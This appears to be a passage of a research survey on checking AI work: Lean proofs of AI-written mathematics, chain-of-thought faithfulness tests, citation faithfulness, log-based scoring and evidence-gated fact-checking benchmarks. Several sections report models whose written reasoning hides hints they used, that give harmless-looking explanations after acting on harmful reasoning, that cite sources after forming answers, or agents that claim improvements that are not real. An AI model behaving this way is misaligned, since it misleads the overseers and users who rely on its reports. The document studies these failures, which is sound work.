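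Someone who knows Lean can find such an error in a short statement. Errors in long statements are harder to find, because the meaning of a statement depends on every definition it uses. Xena reports that a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The classification theorem is that every one of these groups belongs to a known list, which includes 26 exceptional groups. Most of the 26 had no definition in Lean's main library. The definitions on which the formal statement depends are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those of the exceptional groups carefully.

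Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that the company's code proves it. If the code had defined one of the 26 groups wrongly, the real group would normally be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because that would add extra entries to the list and make the theorem easier to prove, as the faulty subtraction did for Goldbach's conjecture.

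### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. According to Xena, for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its code proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper and not the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive result in itself.

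OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main result, but readers who see a Lean file beside a paper could easily assume it does, much as they might assume that a working link supports the sentence before it. The code for Corollary 5.4 is a kind of near-miss evidence, even though every inference in it is valid.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. None of the three came with Lean code. If they had, and the code had followed the written argument, Lean would have rejected the faulty step.

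The two dependent papers also show a limit of grading each paper separately. A grader who accepted the borrowed construction as established might have found no mistake in either paper. The same problem arises when a cited source is wrong. Lean avoids it when the whole chain of results is in code, because each result must then be proved or added as an axiom.

### When the theorem is right and the written proof is wrong

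Even when the formal statement is correct, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it can replace a wrong or unclear step with a different one that works. The code then proves the theorem, but the written proof still contains the faulty step.

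Their main example is OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The proof shows that under certain forces a solution can "blow up", or grow without limit in a finite time. Hales lists the result among the theorems that now have a formal proof, but Bastounis and colleagues find that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve in every case. No program can therefore translate every text perfectly, though an expert or a program could still translate a particular paper correctly.

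How much a mismatch matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, told a reporter that mistakes in stating a problem are serious, but he was less concerned about differences in the argument if the solution still holds (Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*). That is reasonable for someone who only needs the theorem, but less reassuring for someone grading the written reasoning. A true theorem with a faulty written proof is still an unsupported correct answer, even if a separate Lean proof is valid.

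Human mathematics has such cases too. The published proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the company Axiom Math, reports a long list of errors that the company found when it translated the proof into Lean. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34, or about one for every 440 pages, were more significant departures from the published record.

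The most serious error was in one of the published proofs of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves the theorem by a different route. Experts had relied on the classification for decades, and this error did not undermine any of its conclusions.

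Other researchers are trying to keep the written and formal versions of proofs consistent. Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich, who also worked on *Proof or Bluff?*, told Cole that his group had found inconsistencies across publications from OpenAI and Axiom and in 29 other AI-assisted proofs. In some, the written method differed from the logic of the code. The group built a system called HumanLean, which produces more readable Lean code and lists the assumptions and outside results that a proof uses. Human reviewers found no mismatches in a test on nine papers, but with so few papers the true mismatch rate could still be more than one in four. Checking more would require experts who can read both versions, and Vechev says there are already too few of them for the proofs that AI systems are producing.

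## 2023 to 2026: did the system rely on the reasons it gives?

A valid Lean proof establishes its theorem no matter how the AI system found it. Someone who only wants to know whether an answer is justified can treat other evidence the same way. Suppose a system recalls that the designer of the Korlund Bridge studied in Norway, then searches for Texts 1 and 2 and cites them. The reader still has two texts that together support the answer.

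To predict what the system will do next, an evaluator also needs to know whether it relied on the text it cites. Suppose the publisher corrects Text 2 to say that Ilse Tarn studied in Gothenburg. A system that relied on the text will change its answer to "Sweden", but one that relied on memory may keep answering "Norway" and citing the corrected page.

Many researchers take chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, as a description of how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used CoT in their models or datasets and estimated that 244 also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Of the 42 medical papers, 16 did so.

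### Biased prompts and damaged reasoning

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts with added text that suggested a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), this shifted the models' answers significantly, but their written reasoning did not mention the suggestion. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if two versions of a question differ only in the suggestion, and the answer changes but the written reasoning never mentions the suggestion, then that reasoning cannot be the full cause of the answer.

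In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the model's reasoning and then asked it for a final answer. They illustrate their four tests with the example of calculating 5!, which equals 120.

| Test | What replaces the model's reasoning | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | Only the first step, "5! = 1x2x3x4x5" | Whether the model needs the later steps |
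| Add a mistake | A version that gives the product as 100 | Whether the model follows the mistake |
| Reword it | "1 times 2 times 3 times 4 times 5" | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information |
| Use filler | A row of dots | Whether extra computing time alone helps |

A model that ignores the mistake and answers 120 is right, but it has not relied on the written reasoning. The tests therefore measure reliance, not the quality of the answer.

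Models depended heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others, and larger models relied on it less on most of the tasks. Neither the exact wording nor the extra computing time seemed to explain why writing out the reasoning improved accuracy. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that models often needed only a small part of their reasoning to reach the same answer. When the question was split into smaller ones, models changed their answers much more often after testers corrupted the reasoning, which suggests that they were relying on it more.

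These models are now old, but researchers still use the approach. *RFEval* (2026) inserts flawed reasoning into a model's response and checks what the model does next. The model counts as faithful if it follows the flaw to a wrong answer or openly corrects it. It counts as unfaithful if it drops the flawed argument without comment and gives a different answer, because its text no longer explains the answer.

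### Planted hints

In April 2025, Anthropic adapted Turpin's design to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. The test has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

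Acknowledgement rate = (switches that mention the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

If a model switches its answer on 30 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 12 of those cases, its rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. In Anthropic's study, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The total of 41,832 runs matches one run without a hint and six with hints per question for each model. Overall acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates also varied by kind of hint, with models acknowledging only 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% of those that invited them to agree with someone.

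Training a model to reason at length seems to help. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models. In one example from *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, the prompt reports a Stanford professor's opinion. The reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% on this cue, while the larger, non-reasoning Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43.9%.

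A monitor may learn more from reading a model's reasoning than from asking the model for an explanation afterwards. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes earlier cases in which models used a hint in a question but wrote that they saw none. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), models acted on harmful ideas in their reasoning, then gave harmless-looking explanations.

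### What a missing mention shows

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model can fail to mention a hint without its reasoning being unfaithful. Equating the two assumes that a model's internal computation can be turned into a clean step-by-step narrative. If it can't, every written account will leave something out.

This is a good reason not to call a whole chain of thought false because of one omission. But the hint test counts an omission only when the omitted hint changed the answer. An evaluator who reads such reasoning will wrongly predict the system's answer without the hint.

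The objection is stronger when the cue did not change the answer, because a description of how the model reached that answer could reasonably leave the cue out. In the study of monitorability, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67 to 76% of cases, and many did not mention the cue in those cases either. The study calls this hidden unfaithfulness.

### Citations added to an answer already formed

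Wallat and colleagues apply the same idea to citations. They call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the model relied on the document.

If a citation is faithful, altering the relevant information in the cited document should make the model change its statement or base it on something else. Adding irrelevant material should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

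Wallat and colleagues tested the second prediction on Command R+, a model built to answer with citations. It answered real search questions from five retrieved passages. The team took a short phrase from each answer, usually two to four tokens (words or parts of words), added it to a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked again. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The team interprets this as a sign that the model writes its answer first and then cites passages with matching words.

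*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeated the test on a smaller model and added a missing control by counting how often the model cited the passage without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the article on Ledger was still available.

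The effect of planting is the difference between two rates:

Effect = P(cites the passage, with planted words) − P(cites the passage, without them)

On the same set of search questions that Wallat and colleagues used, the smaller model had these results:

| Passage that received the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 |
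| Taken from another question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +10.8 |
| Already cited for another sentence | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 |

The last row shows why the control matters. The researchers had chosen these passages because the model already cited them somewhere in its answer, so the 84% citation rate does not by itself show unfaithful behaviour. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence they had taken the words from, the rate was 13% (9 of 69). The 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported for passages of this type is therefore hard to interpret without a control.

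Even the 14% has another possible explanation. The planting put part of the answer in the cartoon summary, and the researchers had instructed the model to answer from the passages. The model may have cited the summary because it was following that instruction clumsily, not because it was looking for a way to justify an answer it already had. The researchers did not check individual cases by hand to see which explanation fits. The rate also fell to 2.9% on a set of questions answered from general web pages, so no single rate describes the model's behavior.

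### Changing what the source says

The other prediction, that altering a source should alter the answer, gives a more direct test. This counterfactual test checks what the system would have answered if the evidence had been different. An evaluator could replace "Bergen" with "Gothenburg" in Text 2 and ask the Korlund question again.

| Reply after the change | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| "Sweden", citing Text 2 | The system relied on Text 2 |
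| "Norway", still citing Text 2 | It did not rely on what Text 2 says |
| "Norway", noting that Text 2 conflicts with another source | It read Text 2 and rejected it |
| "Norway", citing a different source | It may have had other support from the start |

For an agent, the evaluator can change one of its reasoning steps instead. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces a step with one that contradicts it and reruns the agent from there:

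a* = f(q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, …, s*ₙ)

Here q is the question, s′ₖ is the altered step, the starred steps are the new ones that follow it, and a* is the new answer. If a* is the same as the original answer, the agent may not have needed that step.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran a test of this kind on legal questions, using seven open models. In one illustration, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. In the first prompt, the question is whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. In the second, the facts are the same but the question is about Article 3, which prohibits torture. A model that applies the article it names should find a violation only under Article 8.

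The instructions required models to name the legal authority behind each verdict, and the models named the right one in 66.7 to 100% of responses. Their verdicts changed much less reliably when the authority changed, at rates of 30.0 to 76.7% on the human rights and US Supreme Court tasks and 43.3 to 50.0% on a task about confidentiality agreements.

An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts may violate both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues also ran the test on cases where the correct verdicts differ. Rewording alone changed 13.8 to 23.3% of verdicts on Article 8, while replacing Article 8 with Article 3 changed 31.0 to 58.6%. The models did respond to the article, but part of the measured effect was probably general instability. The figures for individual models are also imprecise, because each model answered only 30 cases per comparison. The 95% confidence interval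 for the 31.0% figure, for example, runs from 13.8 to 48.3%.

In another task, models read an excerpt that cites an earlier court decision and had to choose what that decision had held. Replacing the decision's name with "Doe v. Roe" changed at most 21.7% of answers. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems, because the rest of the excerpt stayed the same and a model that read it carefully might not need the name.

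*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) avoids some of these problems by using simpler material. It runs each question twice, once with a short document that contains the answer and once with an irrelevant document of similar structure, so differences in the output are easier to trace to the document's content.

A system can pass these checks and still have poor judgement. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) altered medical evidence so that it described a toaster as a treatment. After about six mentions, one model's internal state represented "toaster" as a real medical intervention. The model closely followed evidence that a sensible reader would have rejected.

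Kim and Kim suggest a more demanding standard. When the evidence changes, only the reasoning that depends on the changed part should change, irrelevant edits should have little effect, and similar edits should produce similar responses. If Text 2 now says Gothenburg, the system should revise where Tarn studied but not who designed the bridge. This standard helps distinguish a real revision from a random change between runs.

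### When the task is too hard without written reasoning

In August 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, replied to the studies of unfaithful reasoning with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. METR accepts that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but asks whether it contains enough information to monitor a model in practice. It sees written reasoning more as a scratchpad for work that the model can't hold in memory than as the model's account of itself.

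METR tested this with questions that models could not feasibly answer without a clue. Some clues were so hard to use that the model had to work through them in writing. METR found that the reasoning in those cases almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using the clue.

This fits the low rates in Anthropic's study. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* points out that a model can use an easy hint, such as "the answer is C", in a single pass through its network, without writing anything. It probably can't decode a complicated clue that way.

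An evaluator can first ask the model to answer multi-step questions without writing any reasoning. If it usually fails, but succeeds when it can write out its reasoning, the written steps probably contribute to the answer. This doesn't show that the model needed every step, and the result applies only to questions of similar difficulty.

The boundary between tasks that need written reasoning and tasks that don't also moves as models improve. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works out elementary steps internally and writes down only the crucial ones. OpenAI hides the model's original reasoning, so the finding comes from reasoning that researchers induced the model to write. If the finding is right, the model may have completed a missing step silently, and a task that needed written reasoning in 2025 may not need it now. METR's argument should hold longest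 for tasks near the limit of what a model can do.

### Scoring what the log contains

An evaluation can also score the log, the automatic record of what an agent searched for, opened and ran, instead of the system's own account of its work. The simplest check is whether the agent ever opened the sources it cites. *PathAnchor* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to compare each citation with the records opened during the run. The team also changed how the agent received facts from scientific papers, presenting them as ordered paths from material to sensor to signal to system instead of as a loose collection of concepts. The share of answers in which every claim cited an opened record rose from 69.2% to 90.0%.

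Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *PANINI-DR*, turn the log into a score for correct answers. PANINI-DR is a research system in which several AI agents investigate parts of a question and check one another's findings. The team compared it with seven other systems, all using the same underlying model. Its measure, observed support, is:

Observed support = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + c_N s_N) / N

For question i, cᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct, and sᵢ is 1 if a program can find every checkable part of the answer in the evidence saved during the run. The evidence includes search results, opened pages and quotations verified against them. It excludes the agent's own prose about its investigation, so an agent cannot create support by writing that it found some. The one exception is the system Open Deep Search, whose saved evidence includes search summaries written by a model.

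On FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that require facts from several sources, the ranking changed considerably:

| System | Correct | Correct with observed support | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANINI-DR | 79.1% | 66.1% | 13.0 |
| SLEUTH | 77.2% | 55.2% | 22.0 |
| Open Deep Search | 76.0% | 47.6% | 28.4 |
| HyMem | 70.8% | 36.7% | 34.1 |
| PyRAG | 61.9% | 46.6% | 15.3 |

HyMem fell from fourth to last among the eight systems. It can answer without searching and did so on 154 of the questions, so those answers had no retrieved evidence to count. The scores also depend on what each system's software saves. Another system, Re-TRAC, saves its citations but not its search output, so the scorer has to reconstruct the text.

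The program matches words and numbers, so it sometimes accepts unsupported answers and rejects supported ones. One FRAMES question asks how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. PANINI-DR found Rosalynn Carter's date of birth (18 August 1927) and the date of the signing (17 September 1978), and correctly calculated that she was 51. None of the pages it opened contained the number 51, so the answer got no credit. When Turali and colleagues added a check that repeats such calculations from the saved inputs, PANINI-DR's score on FRAMES rose from 66.1% to 72.3%. They could not apply this check to the other systems because those systems' logs did not record calculations in the same way.

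The opposite error is to accept a coincidental match, as TREC's lenient scoring did. A system that opened only Text 1 and guessed "Norway" would pass, because that text mentions western Norway.

To check for such cases, the team had a model remove every claim that the saved evidence did not support and then graded what remained of each answer. On FRAMES, PANINI-DR scored 73.2% and SLEUTH scored 67.1%. PANINI-DR led by about 6 points, compared with 11 under the matching program, so the size of its advantage depends on how one defines support.

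### Comparing beliefs with the evidence so far

Word matching cannot help when an agent is doing original research and no one knows the answer. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares what an agent asserts at each step with the results it has received by then. If an agent writes at step 10 that a larger batch size speeds up training but tests this only at step 14, the claim is untested at step 10, even if the later result confirms it.

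A model extracts the agent's statements and actions from the log, and a program discards any extract whose quotation does not appear word for word in the step it came from. Further questions to the model establish which experiment tested which statement. Prose can introduce a claim, but only the result of an action can support or refute it. Most scores then use one rule:

Score = (opportunities taken) / (opportunities available)

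For example, each experiment is an opportunity to read the result and draw a conclusion. In one run, the agent read the result and drew a conclusion that it did not later withdraw in 30 of 62 experiments. In the same run, 33 of 59 checks changed whether the evidence supported a stated claim. The score for experiments is the average of these two shares, 0.52. A measure with fewer than five opportunities does not count.

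Shi and colleagues scored 119 existing runs on 12 tasks. For two types of task, they could also compare the agents' conclusions with the logged results. In a contest to speed up model training, only 16% of the experiments that agents judged to be improvements had beaten the best result so far. In chip design, 29% had, slightly less than the 31% success rate of experiments on which the agents gave no verdict. In the training contest, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that was not real.

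This method works poorly for agents that write little. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 for experiments, compared with 0.42 to 0.51 for four other models, but its records omit its reasoning. The scorer cannot distinguish unrecorded reasoning from reasoning that never took place, so a low score may reflect gaps in the log.

Logs have a more basic limit, which is that they record what a system read but not what it used. If an agent opens both Korlund texts, cites them and answers "Norway", its log will be the same whether it combined the texts or already remembered the answer. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to rerun the agent with an altered Text 2. A saved log makes this easier, since the rerun can start from the step where the agent opened that text. But the agent's behavior may vary by chance between runs, so the evaluator also needs several reruns with the original text for comparison.

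## 2024 to 2026: rules that withhold credit when evidence is missing

An evaluator who scores both the answer and the evidence must still decide how much credit to give a correct answer with poor evidence. FEVER gave none, a rule that was easy to apply because annotators had marked the right Wikipedia sentences in advance. Since 2024, several tests have extended the idea to open web pages, scientific figures and long business reports. In these sources, the same answer can be supported in many ways, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how the test measures evidence.

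### AVeriTeC's evidence threshold

AVeriTeC is a series of fact-checking contests from several of the researchers behind FEVER. It uses real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. A system must label each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", and submit evidence from the web. The gold evidence is a set of questions that annotators wrote about the claim, with answers they found online.

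One example is a claim by the US politician Morgan Griffith, in November 2020, that the country had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. The gold evidence has three parts: emissions were 7,371 million metric tons in 2007, they were 6,472 million in 2017, and carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The gold verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, describe the first contest. A program compared the submitted question-and-answer pairs with the gold ones using METEOR, a measure of how similar two texts are in wording. It matched each gold pair to a different submitted pair, choosing the matches that gave the highest total:

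Evidence score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

Here n is the number of gold pairs, and mᵢ is the METEOR score of the submitted pair matched to gold pair i, or 0 if the system submitted too few. The gate then works as follows:

A claim scores 1 if the verdict is correct and the evidence score is at least 0.25, and 0 otherwise.

FEVER required at least one complete set of evidence, but this gate does not. If a claim has three gold pairs and the matches score 0.45, 0.35 and 0, the average is 0.27, so the evidence passes even though one of the three pairs is missing.

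The winning team scored 63%, compared with 11% for the organisers' baseline system. But METEOR was a poor measure of evidence. When members of the competing teams rated 278 samples by hand, the automatic scores had almost no correlation with their ratings of how much of the gold evidence a sample covered (0.005) or of its relevance (0.008). One submission contradicted the gold evidence by giving different numbers, but scored highly because the wording was similar. Submitting two extra copies of each question also raised the baseline's evidence score by 2 points and its final score by half a point. The automatic ranking of the teams nevertheless resembled the human one.

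The gate also compared the evidence only with the gold evidence, not with the web page that the system had linked. Some systems wrote an answer with a language model and then looked for a page to attach to it. The organisers separately checked the linked pages for the top four teams, reading 20 answers per team that an automatic entailment program had not accepted. The linked pages supported between 12 and 20 of each team's answers, so the worst of the four had unsupported answers that the gate was not designed to catch.

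### From matching words to matching facts

For the 2025 contest, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, replaced METEOR with Ev2R. In this method, a language model splits the gold evidence into single facts and judges whether the submitted evidence supports each of them:

Evidence recall = (gold facts that the submitted evidence supports) / (all gold facts)

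The organisers changed the threshold to 0.5 because it gave high agreement on 100 claims that annotators had worked through twice. Adding further material does not lower a system's score. *Ev2R* (2024), which introduced the method, likewise told human raters to give a high score for coverage as long as all the gold evidence was present. The contest counted only the first ten items to stop systems from submitting everything they found.

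The new measure agreed better with human ratings, with correlations of 0.40 for coverage and 0.24 for relevance in a sample of 198. These are well above zero but still a weak basis for deciding whether a single verdict gets full marks or none.

Ev2R did not fully solve the problem of alternative evidence either. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of a claim about how much South Africans drink. One system might report that South Africa ranked ninth out of 53 African countries for alcohol consumption, and another that the average person there drank 7.1 litres. Either could be a valid starting point for comparing the country with others, but they share few words, so METEOR would penalise whichever one the annotators had not chosen. Recall has a similar weakness. If the annotators had chosen the ranking, a judge applying the formula strictly would give no credit for the figure of 7.1 litres,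 because it does not support the statement that the country ranked ninth.

A threshold of 0.5 can also give credit to an unsupported verdict. Suppose the gold evidence for Griffith's claim is three facts, and a system finds the figures for 2007 and 2017 but not the rise in 2018. Its recall of 2/3 passes the threshold. If it then guesses "conflicting evidence", it gets full marks, although everything it found points to "supported". This is a serious weakness for multi-step questions, because the missing fact may be the one that decides the answer.

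### How much credit the gate removes

Scores from different years are not comparable because the organisers changed more than the evidence measure. In 2025, systems had to use openly available models, run on a single graphics card and check each claim within a minute on average. The third contest, which Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Automated Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, used claims that combine text with images.

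| Contest | Evidence measure | Threshold | Winner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, text | METEOR | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 2025, text | Ev2R recall | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 2026, text and images | Ev2R recall, plus a comparison of images | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

Comparing the same system's scores with and without the gate would show the gate's effect. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) comes close to providing this comparison for the runner-up in the second contest. The system chose the right verdict for 69.2% of the claims in the development set, scored without an evidence requirement, and got 27.1% on the test set with the gate applied. The two sets contain different claims, but if the system's verdicts were about equally accurate on both, the gate removed credit for more than half of the correct ones.

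The 69.2% figure is also less impressive than it looks. Fact-checkers mostly investigate false claims, and 61% of the claims in the development set are labeled "refuted", so a program that always gave that verdict would score 61%. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) found that the same strategy would score 66% on its own sample of 100 AVeriTeC claims. Under the gate, always giving the same verdict earns credit only for claims where the system has also found acceptable evidence.

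Systems can still score better by favouring the most common label. In 2024, a team called Papelo stopped its system from answering "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", and finished fifth of 21. In 2025, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with either of those labels.

The gate probably removes some credit that is deserved. The raters in 2025 found nearly 80% of the submitted evidence mostly or very relevant to the claim, but judged that 18% of it covered none of the gold evidence. Akhtar and colleagues note that such evidence isn't necessarily wrong, because it may use other sources or arguments.

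The image contest adds a second condition. If a gold item includes an image, a model compares it with the submitted image on a scale from 0 to 10, and a score below 8 cancels the match even if the text is right. But the overall threshold is low. Claims in the test set have about three gold questions each, so a system that finds one item out of three scores 0.33 and passes. Better evidence earns no extra credit above the threshold. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) lists evidence scores of 0.54 for the winner and 0.46 for the runner-up, but their final scores were almost equal, at 0.55 and 0.54.

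### SIN-Bench: "No Evidence, No Score"

*SIN-Bench* (January 2026) tests whether models can find evidence in long scientific papers, under the slogan "No Evidence, No Score". In its question-answering task, which has 158 questions, a model reads a whole paper with the figures in place and returns an answer and an evidence chain. The chain is a list of pairs, each containing a figure from the paper and the model's explanation of what the figure contributes. Models wrote the gold chains, other models screened them, and human experts checked and corrected the result.

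The total combines four scores between 0 and 1. The first is for the answer. A judge model marks it from 0 to 3, and the program divides that mark by 3. The other three scores are for the evidence.

Matching covers only submitted pairs whose figure appears in the gold chain. For each of these pairs, the judge compares the text with the gold text and gives a mark s from 0 to 3.

Matching = the average of s/3 over those pairs, or 0 if there are none.

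Relevance penalises missing and unnecessary pairs. Let c be the number of submitted pairs that have a gold figure and a text mark of at least 2.

P = c / (pairs submitted), R = c / (pairs in the gold chain), Relevance = 2PR / (P + R)

Logic takes the figures that match and checks whether they come in the same order as in the gold chain. *SIN-Bench* defines it with Kendall's τ, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which simplifies to:

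Logic = 1 − (pairs of matched figures in the wrong order) / (all pairs of matched figures)

The overall score is the plain average:

Score = (Answer + Matching + Relevance + Logic) / 4

In an invented example, the gold chain is Figures 2, 5 and 7, in that order, and a model gives a fully correct answer with the following evidence.

| Submitted figure | In the gold chain? | Text mark, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
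| Figure 2 | Yes | 3 |
| Figure 7 | Yes | 2 |
| Figure 5 | Yes | 1 |
| Figure 9 | No | None |

Matching is (3/3 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.67. Two pairs match well enough to count for Relevance, so P is 2/4, R is 2/3, and Relevance is 0.57. Of the three pairings of matched figures, only Figures 5 and 7 are in the wrong order, so Logic is 0.67. The total is (1 + 0.67 + 0.57 + 0.67) / 4 = 0.73. With the same evidence and a completely wrong answer, the model would score 0.48.

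### An average under the name of a gate

Despite the slogan, no part of this formula withholds credit for the answer when evidence is missing. A perfect answer with no evidence gets (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. The formula for Logic is undefined when fewer than two figures match, so this score assumes that Logic counts as 0. If the software entered a neutral 0.5 instead, the answer would get 0.375.

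*SIN-Bench* describes its aim as measuring the joint probability of an answer A and its evidence E, given the document D and the question Q:

P(A, E | D, Q) = P(E | D, Q) × P(A | E, D, Q)

This is a product, and a score that followed the same logic really would give nothing to an answer without evidence.

The average still affects the ranking, as the question-answering results show.

| Model | Answer | Matching | Relevance | Logic | Overall |
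|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.726 | 0.521 | 0.454 | 0.569 | 0.567 |
| GPT-5 | 0.767 | 0.406 | 0.336 | 0.578 | 0.522 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.361 | 0.333 | 0.550 | 0.488 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.476 | 0.341 | 0.234 | 0.514 | 0.357 |

GPT-5 gave the most accurate answers, but its overall score is (0.767 + 0.406 + 0.336 + 0.578) / 4 = 0.522, so it ranks below Gemini 3 Pro. *SIN-Bench* takes this as a sign that GPT-5 relied on knowledge from its training instead of on the paper it was asked about. The scores alone cannot establish that, because a model may use a figure and then describe it badly, or rely on a part of the paper that the gold chain does not include.

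The second explanation points to a weakness that AVeriTeC also has. If a paper reports a result in both a bar chart and a results plot, and the gold chain names only the chart, a model that cites the plot gets no credit for it. The screening models reduced this risk by rating how unique each question's supporting evidence was, and only questions that scored at least 4 out of 5 were kept. But research papers repeat their main findings so often that some questions must still have had alternative evidence.

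The last measure, misleadingly called "Logic", rewards a model for listing figures in the expected order. It does not check whether one step follows from another, so false statements about the right figures could get full marks. In a separate task, where models wrote summaries, *SIN-Bench* suggests that GPT-5 did well on Logic because it had learned how papers usually run, from abstract to method to result. In question answering, all eight models scored between 0.510 and 0.578 on Logic. A random order would average 0.5, so this quarter of the total score did little to distinguish strong models from weak ones.

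Asking for evidence may also improve the answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 0.694 when it only had to answer and 0.726 when it also had to give an evidence chain. *SIN-Bench* suggests that building the chain works like writing out the reasoning first. On 158 questions, however, the difference is about five correct answers, which could easily be chance.

### JADE: one false fact can cancel a conclusion

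A gold chain is hard to write for a request such as finding FDA-certified suppliers of steel tumblers with low shipping costs to the United States, because many different reports could be good and prices change. *JADE*, by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), grades reports on 150 such business questions without any gold evidence. One model turns the report into a checklist of facts, and a second searches the web and gives each fact a verification score V between 0 and 1. A judge then marks the report's reasoning on further yes-or-no questions, giving 1, 0.5 or 0 for each. A question can depend on some of the facts, and JADE applies a gate to each question separately:

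Mark = 0 if any fact that the question depends on has V below a threshold, and otherwise the judge's mark.

The reasoning score is the weighted sum of these marks, divided by the total of the positive weights. The final score is:

Score = (reasoning score, or 0 if it is negative) × (average V over all facts)

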